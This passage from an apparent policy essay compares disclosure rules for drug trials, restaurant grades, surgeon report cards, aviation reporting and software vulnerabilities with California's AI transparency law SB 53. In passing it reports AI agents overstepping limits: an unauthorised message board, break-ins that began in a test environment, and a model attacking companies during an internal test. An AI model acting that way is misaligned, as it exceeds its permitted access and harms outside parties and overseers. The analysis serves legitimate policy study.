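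A posted result may still be inaccurate. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined late-stage trials published in high-impact journals and found at least one discrepancy with the registry in 74% of them. Some discrepancies may have been trivial, but outsiders could find them because the registry holds results in a common format. Outsiders could also measure lateness because the registry holds dates, which sponsors are legally responsible for keeping correct. A similar check on SB 53 would be much harder because California has no central file of transparency reports.

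### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records, tax data on restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B.

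They also found a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. This suggests that scores rose because kitchens had become cleaner, not simply because inspectors had become more generous.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study, and supporters often cited its finding that illness fell. Nobody re-examined that finding for nearly 15 years. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) did so in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, after planning a trial of grades around Seattle. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added illnesses that laboratories and doctors had to report.

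The longer records showed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California, which had peaked before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. From 1997 to 1998, salmonella cases fell from 20.0 to 16.1 per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County. In Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, they fell further, from 20.3 to 12.0.

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the original model to the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated fall in hospital admissions there was about 24%, compared with 27% in their reconstruction of the Los Angeles result. Because the model produced a similar estimate in places that never adopted grades, it can't show that grades reduced admissions in Los Angeles.

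The original model also assumed that, outside Los Angeles, food-borne illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend, but they moved in opposite directions. After correcting this and comparing Los Angeles with its neighbours, Ho and colleagues estimated that mandatory grades had no effect. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so grades may have prevented some illness that could not be detected in such noisy data.

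In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant, and suggested that the new grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The outbreak is a better explanation, because Ho and colleagues found no statistical sign of such a spillover, and it would be odd for grades in Los Angeles to reduce illness more in Orange County than in Los Angeles.

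Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so restaurants and diners may well have responded to the cards. But without evidence that illness fell, it is harder to rule out lenient inspectors as an explanation for the scores. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) had already studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that large differences between inspectors made New York's grades unreliable. AI evaluators could also face pressure to be lenient if a poor grade cost a developer billions of dollars in sales, particularly if the developer had hired them.

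The way a grade is presented also affects how people respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports an experiment in San Francisco in which the review site Yelp added hygiene scores, which the city was already giving, to restaurants' pages. People's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, and a prominent alert for the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%. This suggests that OpenAI's decision to leave AISI's finding out of the Astra card's summary could have affected readers, even though the card itself contained it.

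### Surgeons and sicker patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used national data on elderly heart patients to compare these states with others. They found that patients became better matched with hospitals, but surgeons and hospitals avoided sicker patients. Overall, treatment cost more and health outcomes were worse, especially for the sickest. They concluded that publishing the death rates had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

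The states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can often see risks that the adjustment misses. A surgeon who turns away a patient with those risks improves their published record without operating any better.

An AI developer could similarly improve its record by refusing the hardest tests. For example, it could admit evaluators who test for false answers in a chat window but not those who leave agents running for days with access to a simulated internet. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the tests and requiring the developer to publish any refusal. It would be harder to stop developers from keeping their most troublesome models for internal use, where fewer publication rules apply.

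### Limited immunity in aviation

American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally can't use the report as evidence. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it usually waives the penalty for someone who broke the rule inadvertently and reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

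The arrangement gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else may have noticed. Moran's restrictions on using AI reports against developers are based on the same idea. But NASA cannot punish pilots, while the Commerce Department would both receive AI reports and enforce the reporting duty, so developers might be less candid with it.

Aviation rules also protect the individual who made the mistake, while Moran's bill protects the company. The OpenAI employees who first saw the unauthorised message board might have gained little from legal protection for OpenAI. They would have needed to know that they could report it without harming their own careers. Lawmakers could also copy aviation's condition that the mistake be inadvertent, and deny protection to a developer that knew about a problem but let its agents keep running.

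The number of voluntary reports NASA receives doesn't measure how safe flying is, and the same is true of AI incident reports. Removing names can protect one pilot among many thousands, but it would do little to disguise which of five AI companies had filed a report. Separate rules require aircraft operators to report accidents, which federal investigators examine, so aviation doesn't rely on voluntary reports for the worst events.

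### Deadlines in software security

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell its maker privately and set a date for publishing the flaw. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, gives the maker time to fix the flaw but doesn't let the maker postpone publication indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports between researchers and companies, normally allows 45 days.

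Irregular could have applied such a deadline to the break-ins that began in its test environment. If it had told Google on 31 July and allowed 45 days, it would have published on 14 September, four days before Google confirmed the incidents. A 90-day limit would have expired in late October, well after journalists had uncovered the story. A useful deadline can still be too long when other developers need to know immediately.

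The threat to publish works only if whoever found the problem is free to carry it out. Many security researchers can examine a product without its maker's permission, but METR and Apollo need developers to give them access, and their contracts limit what they can say. A law could give evaluators the same leverage as security researchers by letting them publish after a fixed period regardless of their contracts.

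The comparison with software is closest for faults in safeguards, because a developer can often fix a jailbreak like any other bug. A dangerous capability may have no such fix, especially in a model that anyone can download.

### How closely the cases resemble AI

The table compares the conditions that determined how disclosure worked in each field with those for AI under SB 53.

| Case | Can outsiders count the outcome? | Can readers act on it? | Can the reporter choose what to measure? | Who enforces the rule? |
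|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Yes, from the registry and FDA files | Doctors can prescribe something else | Only before filing the trial plan | The FDA, rarely |
| Restaurant grades | Scores, yes; illness, only roughly | Diners can eat elsewhere | No, inspectors decide | County inspectors |
| Surgeons' report cards | Deaths, yes; patients' prior health, less well | Some patients can choose a surgeon | Partly, by refusing patients | State health officials |
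| Aviation reports | No, reporting is voluntary | The FAA and airlines can fix hazards | Yes | Nobody, but the FAA can punish violations |
| Software flaws | Only the flaws that someone finds | Makers can fix them and users can update | No, the finder decides | The finder, by publishing |
| AI under SB 53 | Poorly, with no central file | Customers can switch; other victims can't | Largely | The state Attorney General |

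AI compares least favourably with other fields on who chooses what is measured. Drug companies must commit to a measure before a trial begins, and restaurants can't choose their inspector's checklist. SB 53 leaves most of these choices to the AI developer, so the selective reporting of antidepressant trials is a particularly relevant warning.

Readers also have trouble acting on disclosures, even in fields where the public uses the product directly. In the research that Ho and colleagues review, nursing home report cards led patients to choose higher-rated homes, but the effect was "minimal". School grades affected house prices at first, but the effect later weakened. Companies that a model attacks during an internal test cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy the model, so disclosure has to help them mainly through what officials and other developers do in response.

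### Agreement and conflict with the theory

The antidepressant trials fit the theory that sellers can hide bad results when buyers don't know which tests took place. The evidence on restaurants is less clear. Jin and Leslie found that grades had similar effects whether a city required restaurants to display them or only allowed them to, as the theory of unravelling predicts. But restaurants may have displayed their grades voluntarily because they expected their city to require it soon.

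*Incomplete Disclosure* describes a voluntary grading system in which many restaurants didn't display their grades. The better A restaurants were less likely to display theirs, while weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants used their grades to stand out. The study's explanation is that the best restaurants withheld their grades to signal that they didn't need them. This contradicts basic unravelling theory, which predicts that the best sellers disclose first. If leading AI developers behaved like the best restaurants, customers who treated silence as a sign of danger could sometimes punish the wrong company.

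None of these cases tests the theory's most worrying prediction, that compulsory publication can discourage testing. Drug companies can't skip their trials, because the FDA won't approve a drug without them. Inspectors visit restaurants whether or not the owners agree, and a surgeon's results exist without anyone ordering a test. Pilots usually know about their own mistakes, and independent researchers look for software flaws without the maker's help. These fields show how people treat information that already exists or that someone else collects, but not whether an AI developer would keep looking for problems it had to publish.

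AI models also change much faster than drugs. The median clinical trial in DeVito and colleagues' study took 424 days from completion to the submission of results. A report on GPT-6 Astra delayed that long after release would appear in November 2027, but OpenAI had released a successor by the end of November 2026. With few developers, it is easier to check whether each complies promptly, but researchers have few companies to compare when measuring a law's effect.

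The effect of a disclosure law is even harder to measure when the harm is rare. Suppose a law cut serious incidents by 20%. Researchers would need about 350 incidents before the law and 280 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if every incident were independent and nothing else changed. Even with an average of 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in Los Angeles, an outbreak misled researchers. Catastrophes caused by AI will hopefully remain far too rare for this kind of comparison, so researchers would have to study more frequent events, such as near misses, late reports and omitted test results.
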